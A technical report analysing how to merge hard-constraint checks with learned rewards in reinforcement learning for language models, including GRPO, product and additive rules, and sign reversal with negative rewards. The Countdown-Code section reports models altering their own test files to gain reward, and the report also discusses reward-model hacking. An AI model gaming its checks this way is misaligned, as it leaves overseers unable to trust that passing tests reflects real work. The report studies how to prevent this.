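# Multiplying hard-constraint checks into a learned reward: how it fails and how the alternatives compare

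## Hard constraints, learned rewards and ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning gives a numerical score to each response or action a model produces, then trains the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models often have two scores for a response. One comes from a reward model, a separate neural network that predicts which responses people prefer. The other comes from a check on whether the response followed a firm rule, such as a ban on giving out private addresses. The training algorithm requires a single score, so the developers have to choose how to combine the two.

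One way to combine a hard-constraint check with a learned reward is to multiply them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 used the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Roboticists also have to combine rewards with constraints, such as avoiding collisions and staying within motor limits, and much of the theory comes from robotics.

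### From preferences to a learned reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect judgements about which of two responses is better and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

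OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shows the second step in detail. About 40 contractors produced the human data. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the learned reward r. Its training assumes that the difference between two learned rewards fixes the odds of a preference:

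P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A judge should prefer the first response about 62% of the time if its reward is 0.5 higher than the second's, and about 95% of the time if it is 3 higher. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual preferences as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only differences in reward, the scale has no fixed zero, and r can be negative, zero or positive.

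The learned reward therefore predicts judges' preferences, which are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Judges can also be models. The Chinese company DeepSeek built 66,000 preference pairs for its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by asking an earlier model to judge each pair four times and keeping the pairs with a clear winner.

A preference score also reflects a rule only if the judges applied it. For potentially harmful requests, the InstructGPT team prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. A reward model can fit such data correctly and still give a high score to a response that breaks a rule.

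### Advantages and GRPO

In the third step the language model becomes the policy, the usual name for whatever chooses the actions. It writes a response, and the response gets a reward. The training algorithm then computes the change to the model's parameters that would make this response more likely, and multiplies that change by a weight before applying it. A positive weight makes the response more likely, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a weight of zero changes nothing.

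Using the raw reward as the weight makes the updates vary widely depending on which responses happen to be sampled. Most algorithms therefore first subtract a baseline, which estimates the reward the policy usually gets on the prompt. The difference is called the advantage. If a response gets a reward of 5 on a prompt where the baseline is 6, its advantage is −1.

Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, obtains its baseline from a second large network trained alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them all and uses the group's own mean as the baseline:

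A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here r_i is whatever reward response i received, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16. When a single score covers the whole response, every token (a word or piece of a word) in it gets the same advantage. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and keeps the policy close to a reference model.

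GRPO therefore makes a violation less likely only if it scores below the average of the responses sampled with it, whatever its absolute score. If all the responses in a group score the same, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of an advantage but not its sign, and it enlarges small differences when a group's scores are close together.

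### Checks and hard constraints

A check, c, tests compliance with one rule. It gives 1 for compliance, 0 for violation, or a value between them for partial compliance. The simplest checks are programs. In DeepSeek-R1's training, one rule compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, a compiler ran submitted code against test cases, and another rule looked for the tags that should enclose the model's reasoning. Other checks are learned. DeepSeek-R1's developers also trained a safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. Yuan and colleagues use a graded safety score that gives 1 for full compliance, 0 for severe or definite violations, and intermediate values for borderline cases of low severity.

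The choice of test matters because c records whether a response passes a test, which is not quite the same as whether it complies with the constraint. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of checking on a benchmark where the task is to pick the response that better follows an instruction: generated code, the language model QwQ-32B acting as judge, and a combination that sends each constraint to the better-suited checker.

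| Checker | Accuracy on length, format and keywords | Accuracy on style and content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Language model only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code and language model | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Code presumably does badly on style because a program that counts words passes both responses and cannot choose between them. The language model is poor at counting. Even together, the two pick the wrong response, or none, in four cases out of ten, so c introduces considerable error into any method that relies on it.

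Peng and colleagues call length, format and keyword requirements "hard" constraints, meaning that they can be verified with simple rules. In this report, a hard constraint is a rule that is meant to hold whatever could be gained by breaking it. Preferences can be traded off, so a response can lose a little on tone and make up for it on accuracy. A hard constraint may be difficult to test, such as a rule against answers that would help somebody build a weapon, and an easily tested rule may be unimportant.

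Whether a rule is a hard constraint depends on how c enters training, not on the number c itself. DeepSeek-R1's developers added the score for correct formatting to the score for a correct answer with equal weight, so a correct answer can offset bad formatting.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to state a problem with both a reward and a rule. A Markov decision process describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. It collects a reward at each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, who train walking robots this way, give the definition, which for a single rule is:

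maximise E[Σ γᵗ R_t] over policies, subject to E[Σ γᵗ C_t] ≤ d

R_t and C_t are the reward and the cost at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. Each additional rule has its own cost and limit d.

When a language model gets one score for one complete response, the problem has only one step. With the cost written as 1 − c, the aim is to maximise the average of r while keeping the average of 1 − c at or below d. If the check gives only 0 or 1, the average cost is the share of responses that break the rule, so d = 0.01 allows one violation in a hundred. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies this formulation to GRPO. In its simplest experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, with limits of 0.01 on stepping into lava and on letting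 the battery run low.

In robotics, constraints can reduce the work of tuning a reward. Engineers who train a walking robot on reward alone often balance more than ten reward terms, and the tuning can take months. Kim and colleagues turned joint limits, motor limits and a ban on ground contact by anything but the feet into constraints, and needed only three reward terms. A joint-angle limit has a physical meaning, and software can often read it from the robot's description file, whereas engineers have to find the relative weight of "avoid that angle" and "walk faster" by trial.

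Still, a limit on an average is weaker than a hard constraint, because it permits rare violations whenever d is above zero. Setting d to zero would in theory remove this difference, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it practically never occurs. But a policy that acts partly at random in a partly random environment can hardly meet that limit. Kim and colleagues make this point and use a small positive limit instead. The same difficulty applies to language models, which sample words from a probability distribution that seldom assigns exactly zero to any word.

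The formulation keeps reward and cost separate, so no amount of reward makes a policy acceptable if its cost is over the limit. Merging r and c into one number loses that guarantee unless the merging rule restores it.

### Four responses and four ways to score them

To compare the merging rules, suppose a user asks for a letter of complaint about a former landlord, and the hard constraint forbids giving out a private person's home address. The model writes four letters, each with a learned reward r and a check c.

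| Response | (r, c) | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | a good letter without the address |
| B | (2.5, 0) | a slightly better letter that includes the address |
| C | (−1, 1) | a poor letter without the address |
| D | (−1, 0) | an equally poor letter that includes the address |

Hard constraints exist for conflicts like the one between A and B. By the formula above, judges would prefer B to A about 62% of the time, because the address makes the letter more useful. C and D have the same learned reward, so only the check distinguishes them.

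If GRPO used r alone, the group mean would be 0.625 and the standard deviation about 1.63, giving advantages of roughly 0.84 for A, 1.15 for B and −0.99 for both C and D. Training would push hardest towards B, the better-written violation, and would treat C and D alike. Any method meant to enforce the rule should rank A above B and C above D.

Four ways of bringing in the check recur in the literature:

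- The product rule multiplies, and trains on r × c.
- An additive penalty subtracts, and trains on r − λ(1 − c), where the weight λ is the price of a full violation.
- A lexicographic rule ranks by priority: it compares responses on c first, and on r only where c ties.
- Rejection removes every response with c = 0 and leaves r to judge the rest.

Working systems mix these methods. Yuan and colleagues use a product as the reward during reinforcement learning, but they reject unsafe examples in the earlier stage, where the model imitates example answers. Peng and colleagues allow the verdicts of their two checkers to be averaged or multiplied, and chose the average for their main runs. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a text-recognition reward with thirty-four components, in which a length factor multiplies seven of the content scores and a separate penalty for excessive length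 is subtracted from the total. For outputs that are too short, its developers kept only the multiplier, because a penalty could have ranked an empty output above one containing half the page.

Designers usually think of the multiplier as a gate, a factor that lets another signal through in full, in part or not at all. With c = 1 the learned reward passes untouched, with c = 0.5 half of it passes, and with c = 0 none does. But multiplication is symmetric, so r is just as much a gate on c. In their work on keeping responses short, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, state the point as a derivative. For a task reward R and a length factor S,

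∂(R × S) / ∂S = R

so a small change in the length factor moves the total in proportion to the task reward. In the sum R + λS the same derivative is λ, whatever the task reward happens to be.

This arrangement makes sense for length because brevity is worth little in a wrong answer and more in a right one. Li and colleagues intend it, and their analysis keeps both R and S between 0 and 1. A rule against disclosing addresses is different, because its importance should not depend on how well the letter reads. Under the product rule, a violation changes the score by exactly r, which is 3 points if the reward model gives the response a 3 and 0.3 points if it gives a 0.3. The reward model therefore determines how much the check counts, even though nobody trained it to weigh the disclosure rule.

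## How multiplying a check into the reward works

The product rule works best when the learned reward is never negative. Two of the four landlord letters have a learned reward of −1. Applying the function σ, which the reward model's training already uses, maps all four rewards into the range from 0 to 1 and keeps their order. The rewards become 0.88 for A, 0.92 for B, and 0.27 each for C and D.

Multiplying by the check leaves the rewards for A and C unchanged and reduces those for B and D, the two letters with the address, to 0. GRPO then gives A an advantage of 1.65, C −0.05, and B and D −0.80 each. Training now makes B less likely, whereas B had the highest advantage without the check. A now ranks above B and C above D, as they should.

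The violation takes away each letter's entire learned reward, which is 0.92 points for B and only 0.27 for D. When learned rewards are at or above zero, the advantage is that the penalty grows with the reward, so no learned reward is high enough to make up for c = 0. A fixed penalty of 1 point stops working once breaking the rule raises r by more than 1.

With a graded check, though, good writing can make up for a partial violation. Suppose the check gave B a 0.5 because the letter named the street but not the house number. B's product would be 0.46, higher than the 0.27 of letter C, which keeps the rule completely.

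### The product within a group

For their length factor, Li and colleagues split the difference between a response's score and the group mean into parts, and the same algebra holds for a check:

r × c − mean(r × c) = r × (c − mean c) + mean c × (r − mean r) − Cov(r, c)

The covariance, Cov(r, c), is positive if the higher-scoring responses in the group also tend to comply. It is the same for every response, so it shifts them all equally. In the group of four letters it is about −0.005, and the other two terms account for nearly all of each response's total.

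| Letter | r | c | Check term: r × (c − mean c) | Quality term: mean c × (r − mean r) | Difference from group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 1 | +0.44 | +0.15 | +0.59 |
| B | 0.92 | 0 | −0.46 | +0.17 | −0.29 |
| C | 0.27 | 1 | +0.13 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.27 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.29 |

B gains 0.17 for its quality and loses 0.46 for the address. D loses only 0.13 for the same address, but it also loses 0.16 for being a poor letter, so they tie. Any two complete violations tie because both have a product of 0, so quality matters only among responses that comply at least in part.

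In the sum r + λc, the check has a fixed weight λ, and a letter's difference from the group mean is (r − mean r) + λ × (c − mean c). (Subtracting a penalty of λ(1 − c) gives the same differences because the extra constant cancels.) Half of the letters comply, so a violation moves a letter down by λ/2. B's learned reward is 0.34 above the mean, so training pushes against B only if λ is more than about 0.68. A weight between 0.04 and about 0.68 ranks A above B but still leaves B with a positive advantage.

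GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the check's force depends on how large r is compared with the other scores in the group, not on r alone. If all four learned rewards were ten times smaller, all four products would be too, and the advantages would not change. Some developers leave out the division, and then the absolute size of r matters as well.

The two formulas also differ when every response in a group breaks the rule completely. With a product, every reward is then 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With a sum, the check cancels out but the responses still differ in r, so training moves towards the better-written violations.

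### Why designers choose it

Designers who multiply a check by a learned reward usually want to avoid choosing a weight between the two, and to prevent a model from gaining reward by satisfying only the easier one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) give both reasons in *Right in the Right Way*, where they multiply a correctness check by a learned reward for human-like style.

Experiments in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) show why a weight can be hard to choose. The team trained language models on mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached almost the full length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness score fell. With a larger model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a set of competition problems,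 by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the model's adherence to the length limit.

The team then gave the length point only when the answer was correct. A correct short answer scored 2 points, a correct long one scored 1, and a wrong answer scored 0. The table shows the AIME results for GRPO and for GDPO, the team's variant, which normalises each reward separately before adding them.

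| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, length point always available | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point always available | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate protected accuracy, as intended, but compliance with the length limit fell. That tradeoff is good if length is a preference. If the limit were a hard constraint, this design would put the wrong signal first, because a correct answer gets a point even when it breaks the limit, whereas a plain product of the two signals would give it zero.

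*StructReward* (2026) uses a similar mixture to train models that reason about images and text. Its reward adds 0.10 for correct formatting, 0.25 for a correct final answer, and up to about 0.86 for good intermediate steps. It multiplies the intermediate-step term by 1 if the final answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. If every component runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, however good its steps look.

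Even where r is positive, the product does not remove trade-offs altogether. For a check that gives only 0 or 1, the average product is the share of responses that comply times the average learned reward of those responses:

E[r × c] = P(c = 1) × E[r | c = 1]

Suppose one policy always complies and its responses average a reward of 0.75. Another complies 95% of the time, and its compliant responses average 0.80. The second policy has the higher overall average, 0.76, even though its violations receive zero. A model can therefore increase its average reward by taking risks that sometimes lead to violations, as long as the gain exceeds the learned reward it loses when it fails the check.

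### Evidence from length control

Most experiments with multiplied rewards concern length, correctness or style. OpenAI's work, which multiplies helpfulness and safety scores, is one of the few that involve a rule like the ban on addresses. Li and colleagues' work on length has the most detailed comparison of ways to combine the signals.

Their method multiplies the task reward by

S = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

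With α = 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The team compared this product with sums that used several values of λ. With every sum, responses shrank rapidly and the task reward fell, while with the product the task reward kept rising. A sum rewards brevity even in a bad answer, so the model can easily raise the total by shortening its answers.

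Li and colleagues also tested the product with a learned reward. They trained two chat models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on prompts from a public collection of human preferences, with a separate reward model as judge. Because its raw scores can be negative, the team subtracted the score of a reference response to the same prompt and put the difference through σ:

R = σ(raw score of the response − raw score of the reference)

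This keeps R between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a response as good as the reference, so the results don't show how the product behaves when rewards are negative.

On Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark scored by a judge model, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled its average response length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the length factor, the model scored 92.8 and averaged 1,178 tokens. The smaller model scored about the same with the factor as without it (85.9 and 85.8), but used 1,377 tokens instead of 2,374. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, ordinary GRPO lowered the smaller model's score from 40.1 to 33.9, while training with the factor raised it to 44.1. These are strong results for length control, but the baseline had no length control, so they do not show that a well-tuned sum would do worse.

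Li and colleagues also compared the product with a threshold gate, which applies the length penalty only to responses whose reward exceeds some value τ. When the task reward is always 0 or 1, the gate and the product can give identical scores, because both leave a wrong answer at 0 and apply the full penalty to a right one. A learned reward takes values in between, and someone has to choose τ. Every threshold the team tried gave a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and made responses shorter than those of the untrained model. Unlike the product, the gate has a jump at τ, where a slightly better response suddenly incurs the penalty, and the team blames this jump for the results.

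Using a product only partly removes the need to choose a weight. Li and colleagues removed λ but still had to choose α, and used 0.33 for mathematics and code and 0.00133 for chat. At the chat setting, a response twice the average length loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. Such a small factor can probably still matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

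They chose α with a short calibration run, aiming for the largest value at which a top-scoring response of average length would almost always keep an advantage of at least zero. This method is easier to interpret than trying out values of λ, but α still has to be tuned.

The calibration cannot protect every good response, because when nearly all the responses in a group have the top task reward, those longer than average get negative advantages however small α is. This is undesirable for length, since a correct answer may need the extra words, but it would be useful for a hard constraint, where responses that comply less should get lower advantages than equally good ones that comply more.

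### Evidence from a correctness check and a learned reward

Damani and colleagues' method, VARL, is closer to r × c. The check is a verifier, such as a set of unit tests, that gives 1 or 0. The learned reward comes from a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a response came from a set of example answers rather than the model being trained. The examples are usually written by humans, so responses that are both correct and human-like get the highest reward. The discriminator's estimate lies between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues require this factor to be positive because a negative one would give correct responses a lower reward than incorrect ones.

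In one experiment on 22,000 faulty Python programs, VARL raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65% and kept the changes small, as human repairs usually are. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs. Adding the two signals instead of multiplying them made little difference. A small edit looks human whether or not it works, so the discriminator rewards small edits under either formula, and small edits don't conflict with passing the tests.

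The choice mattered much more on Countdown-Code, a task that gives the model an easy way to cheat. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns a solution file together with the file that tests it, and it can pass by altering the tests. Suppose the discriminator gives an altered test file 0.05 and an honest attempt 0.5. The possible scores are then:

| Outcome | Tests passed | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
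|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered tests | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the sum, cheating earns about twice as much as an honest failure and 70% as much as an honest success. The product lowers the second figure to 10%, but cheating still earns slightly more than an honest failure, so the product discourages cheating mainly when the model can sometimes solve the problem honestly. VARL went through a short period of cheating around step 30 of training, before the rate fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suspect that the discriminator learned to recognise the cheating once it became common.

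The paper also reports that models trained with VARL altered the tests to gain undeserved reward in about 1% of cases, against more than 96% for models that first imitated the examples and then trained on the verifier alone. Those baseline runs tried three settings, including zero, of a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point. None of them used a discriminator. The gap therefore measures the effect of adding a discriminator and multiplying it in, not the difference between using a product and using a sum.

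Countdown-Code also reverses the usual roles, since the model cheated the check and the learned reward was low for cheating. This is good evidence that a low value in either factor can keep the total reward low, but weaker evidence that a reliable check can offset a learned reward that is higher for violations.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests that more directly by training a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The learned reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from camera images. Robometer often gives high scores to a robot that opens the wrong drawer. As a check, the team used a classifier they had trained on labelled attempts at this task, which gives a probability instead of a strict 0 or 1. The table shows changes in percentage points from a starting policy that opened the right drawer 23.0% of the time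 and failed by opening the wrong one 16.6% of the time.

| Training reward | Correct drawer | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward only | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Learned reward × check | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Check only | +15.8 | −1.2 |

The product clearly beats the learned reward alone, but the check alone does just as well. The small differences between the last two rows are well within the margin of error, so multiplying by Robometer's score added nothing measurable. This makes sense for a task where the check covers everything the developers want. In the landlord example, the check covers only the address, so training on c alone would not reward the model for writing a good letter.

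### Evidence from instruction following and search

Systems that train models to follow instructions must often combine several checks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a reward that is positive only if a response meets every condition on a list. For conditions scored 0 or 1, this amounts to multiplying the checks. It prevents a model from making up for a missing keyword with the right length, but the reward doesn't include a learned measure of quality.

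*LsrIF* (2026) uses a learned reward for requirements that a program cannot test, such as style. When an instruction lists steps in order, each failed step multiplies the reward for every later step by a number between 0 and 1, so a failed check reduces the learned reward without cancelling it. If the number were 0.5, two early failures would leave a later step with a quarter of its reward.

Peng and colleagues trained on the average of their two checkers' verdicts, so a response that satisfies only the code checker or only the language-model judge still earns 0.5. Their model scored 84.5% on the instruction benchmark IFEval, compared with 76.2% when trained without the code checker and 74.7% without the judge. Two checkers therefore worked better than one, and averaging their verdicts was enough to get a large benefit. None of the runs multiplied the verdicts, so the results are no reason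 to prefer multiplying.

A search system has a direct comparison of a gate with a weighted sum. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained a model to write answers for the search page of RedNote, a Chinese social platform. They score each answer on nine "bottom-line" checks and on a set of softer qualities, such as usefulness and brevity. The reward is B × U, where U is a weighted average of the softer scores and B combines the nine checks s₁ to s₉, each between 0 and 1:

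B = [(s₁ + 0.01)/1.01 × … × (s₉ + 0.01)/1.01]^(1/9)

The team trained another model on a weighted sum of the same scores. The gated model did better on most measures. It averaged 0.984 against 0.971 for avoiding invented facts, 0.993 against 0.973 for format, and 0.709 against 0.586 for use of evidence. It was slightly worse on basic answer quality, at 0.988 against 0.991. The scores come from the same reward system that trained both models, so they are better evidence of how well each formula optimises those scores than of how good the answers are. Human experts also preferred the gated model to several baselines in a blind test on 1,000 queries.

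Wu and colleagues describe the bottom-line checks as hard constraints that include safety. The nine checks cover invented facts, basic quality and format, but none tests separately for dangerous content. Despite the name "bottom-line", failing a check lowers the reward without reducing it to zero. An answer that fails one check completely and passes the other eight has B ≈ 0.60, so it keeps about 60% of its reward. With a U of 0.9, it would score 0.54 and beat an answer that passed every check but had a U of 0.5.

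The ninth root causes most of this softening. Without the root, multiplying the nine terms would leave about 1% of the reward after one complete failure. The root keeps small imperfections in several checks from wiping out the reward, but it also leaves much of the reward in place after a single serious violation.

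## When the learned reward is negative

Multiplying a score by a number between 0 and 1 moves it towards zero, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. When the learned reward is negative, a violation therefore raises the product instead of lowering it, a failure called sign reversal.

It appears in the landlord letters as soon as training uses their raw rewards, without the function σ that made them all positive:

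| Letter | r | c | r × c | Advantage from r alone | Advantage from r × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.84 | 1.61 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | −0.23 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.99 | −1.15 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.99 | −0.23 |

The mean product is 0.25. A scores higher than B, as it should. But C and D are equally poor letters, and D, the only one of the two that discloses the address, scores a full point higher. C is 1.25 below the mean and D is 0.25 below, so training pushes against C five times as hard. With r alone, it would have pushed against both equally, so the check does harm for this pair.

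This happens because the check term from the previous section, r × (c − mean c), reverses sign when r is negative. Half the letters comply, so C loses 0.5 for leaving the address out and D gains 0.5 for including it. The gain from disclosing the address grows as the writing gets worse, and for a letter with r = −4, disclosure would be worth 4 points.

A graded check has the same problem. If a bad letter has r = −2, it scores −2 with full compliance, −1 with a partial violation (c = 0.5), and 0 with a complete violation. Its score rises the further it departs from the rule.

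The length factor that Li and colleagues multiply into the reward would fail in the same way. At their setting for mathematics, a response of average length with a reward of −2 would score −1.50, and an equally bad response twice as long would score higher, at −1.20. They describe multiplication as "naturally generalizing to arbitrary reward scales", which is true of scales that differ only by a positive factor but not of scales that extend below zero. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, use the method as a baseline and state that it needs non-negative rewards to control length in the intended direction. In robotics, *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that a multiplied penalty shrinks exactly when the robot violates a constraint.

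Pulling scores towards zero from both sides is sometimes the right thing to do. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes a system that scores each step of a model's reasoning about an image. It multiplies the scores of steps that depend on the image by an estimate of how reliably the model has read it. If the reading is unreliable, good and bad scores both shrink towards neutral, because neither can be trusted much. But violating a hard constraint should lower the score, and multiplying by c = 0 only discards the reward model's score.

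### When training makes violations more likely

In the table, B and D still have negative advantages, so training makes both less likely, if only slightly. It can get worse. A complete violation always has a product of 0, so under GRPO its advantage is

(0 − mean(r × c)) / std(r × c)

This is positive whenever the mean product is negative. With a check that gives only 0 or 1, that happens whenever the compliant responses in the group have a negative average reward. Training then makes complete violations more likely, no matter how good or bad they are.

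Adding a constant to every learned reward is enough to move the letters from one case to another:

| Constant added to r | Products (A, B, C, D) | Advantages (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1, 0, −4, 0 | 0.15, 0.76, −1.68, 0.76 |
| 0 | 2, 0, −1, 0 | 1.61, −0.23, −1.15, −0.23 |
| +3 | 5, 0, 2, 0 | 1.59, −0.86, 0.12, −0.86 |

With 3 added, A ranks above B and C ranks above D, so training discourages both violations. With 3 subtracted, training most favours the two letters that disclose the address.

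If GRPO used r alone, all three rows would give identical advantages. *Shop-R1* (2025), a paper on training language models to imitate online shoppers, includes a short proof. Adding a constant to every reward moves the group mean by the same amount, and multiplying every reward by a positive number changes the standard deviation by the same factor, so both cancel. The position of zero therefore has no effect until the reward is multiplied by a constraint check.

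After that it matters a great deal, because

(r + k) × c = r × c + k × c

Adding k to the learned reward before the multiplication has the same effect as giving k points for compliance. With k = −3, the training reward is 3 points lower for keeping the rule. The constant acts like the weight in an additive penalty, but nobody chose its value.

Groups with poor compliant responses may well be common on the prompts where the check matters most, those where the user wants something the rule forbids. Following the rule usually makes a response to such a prompt less useful, so a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness will tend to give compliant responses low scores.

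### Why nothing fixes the zero point

Most reward models learn from preferences through the formula σ(r₁ − r₂), known as the Bradley–Terry model. Let x be the prompt, y₁ and y₂ two responses to it, and k(x) any number that depends on the prompt alone. Adding k(x) to both rewards gives

σ([r(x, y₁) + k(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + k(x)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The constant cancels, so both versions of the reward fit every preference in the dataset equally well, and collecting more preferences of the same kind does not help tell them apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the zero level "arbitrary for each prompt". A reward model could score the landlord letters 3 points higher and the responses to the next prompt 3 points lower without making any of its predictions worse.

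One part of a typical reward model shows this concretely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the common design as

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where h is a list of features that the network computes from the prompt and response, w holds their weights, and b is a single number added to every score. In a comparison, b cancels. The preference loss therefore gives no reason to change it, and b stays near its starting value unless some other part of training moves it. Raising b by 3 would turn the middle row of the last table into the bottom one. Whether the product rule enforces a constraint can thus depend on a parameter that preference training never sets.

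Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general theory of such gaps in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They ask which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of a given type, and whether this ambiguity matters for a given use. It doesn't matter if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use.

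One of their theorems covers noisy comparisons between whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. Apart from transitions the agent can never reach, these comparisons determine the reward up to one kind of change, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The function Φ assigns a number to each state and must give every starting state the same number k. Over a whole trajectory, the Φ terms cancel except for the −k from the starting state, so every trajectory's total reward drops by k. The comparisons therefore determine the differences in total reward between trajectories, but not the totals themselves.

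In that setting, only one constant is undetermined, because the comparisons can pair trajectories with different starting states. A language model's starting state is the prompt, and judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant. Preferences between gambles over trajectories would still leave both the constant and the scale undetermined.

Comparisons between fragments of trajectories determine the zero point of the reward, because one possible fragment is empty and has a total reward of exactly 0. The equivalent for a language model would be to ask judges whether a response is better than no response.

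Preference data don't determine what constant is added to a learned reward. The choice of constant doesn't affect ordinary GRPO, as the proof in *Shop-R1* implies, but it does affect r × c. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) similarly warns that the results of non-linear transformations of a learned reward depend on this constant.

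Other kinds of data can fix the level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels for individual responses, tied to fixed thresholds of quality. Numerical ratings also work, for a reason that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, set out. When a reward model learns to predict ratings, its squared error on a group of responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

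error = error in the differences within the group + (mean reward − mean rating)²

A pairwise loss has no equivalent of the last term. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without it, on 5,239 prompts with four rated responses each. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, ranked 76.1% of pairs within a prompt correctly without the term and 75.3% with it. They then used each version to select the best 30% of responses from a pool covering 1,123 new prompts, which requires scores to be comparable between prompts. Without the term, the selected responses were 0.118 points worse on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model can evidently be slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt and worse at scoring consistently across prompts. Benchmarks that only compare responses to the same prompt, such as RewardBench, cannot reveal the second problem.

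In practice, though, the levels contain information about quality. The same team took six published reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which removes the level but keeps every ranking within a prompt. The 30% of responses that the models then selected were worse by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points, even though their training had not required the levels to be informative. The levels are probably informative because one network scores all prompts, and what it learns about good responses to one carries over to others.

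This is some reassurance, but it does not establish where zero falls on the model's scale. Adding 3 to every score would leave all of those selections unchanged but could change the sign of many products. Even a fixed zero can be in the wrong place for multiplication. If 0 means "as good as a typical response", ratings can determine the zero point, but about half of all responses will score below it.

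### Normalising before or after multiplying

Many training systems standardise rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If any two rewards differ, doing this before multiplying by the check always makes sign reversal possible, because at least one reward lies below the mean and becomes negative. Adding a constant before standardising does not prevent this, because subtracting the mean removes the constant.

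Standardising r for the letters gives 0.84, 1.15, −0.99 and −0.99. Multiplying by the check leaves A at 0.84 and C at −0.99 but sets B and D, which disclose the address, to 0, so D still beats C.

GRPO already subtracts the mean after multiplying, but this cannot correct the order. Subtracting the same number from every product leaves the one-point gap between D and C unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation only rescales it.

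| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, then standardise | 1.61 | −0.23 | −1.15 | −0.23 |
| Standardise, multiply, standardise again | 1.35 | 0.06 | −1.47 | 0.06 |
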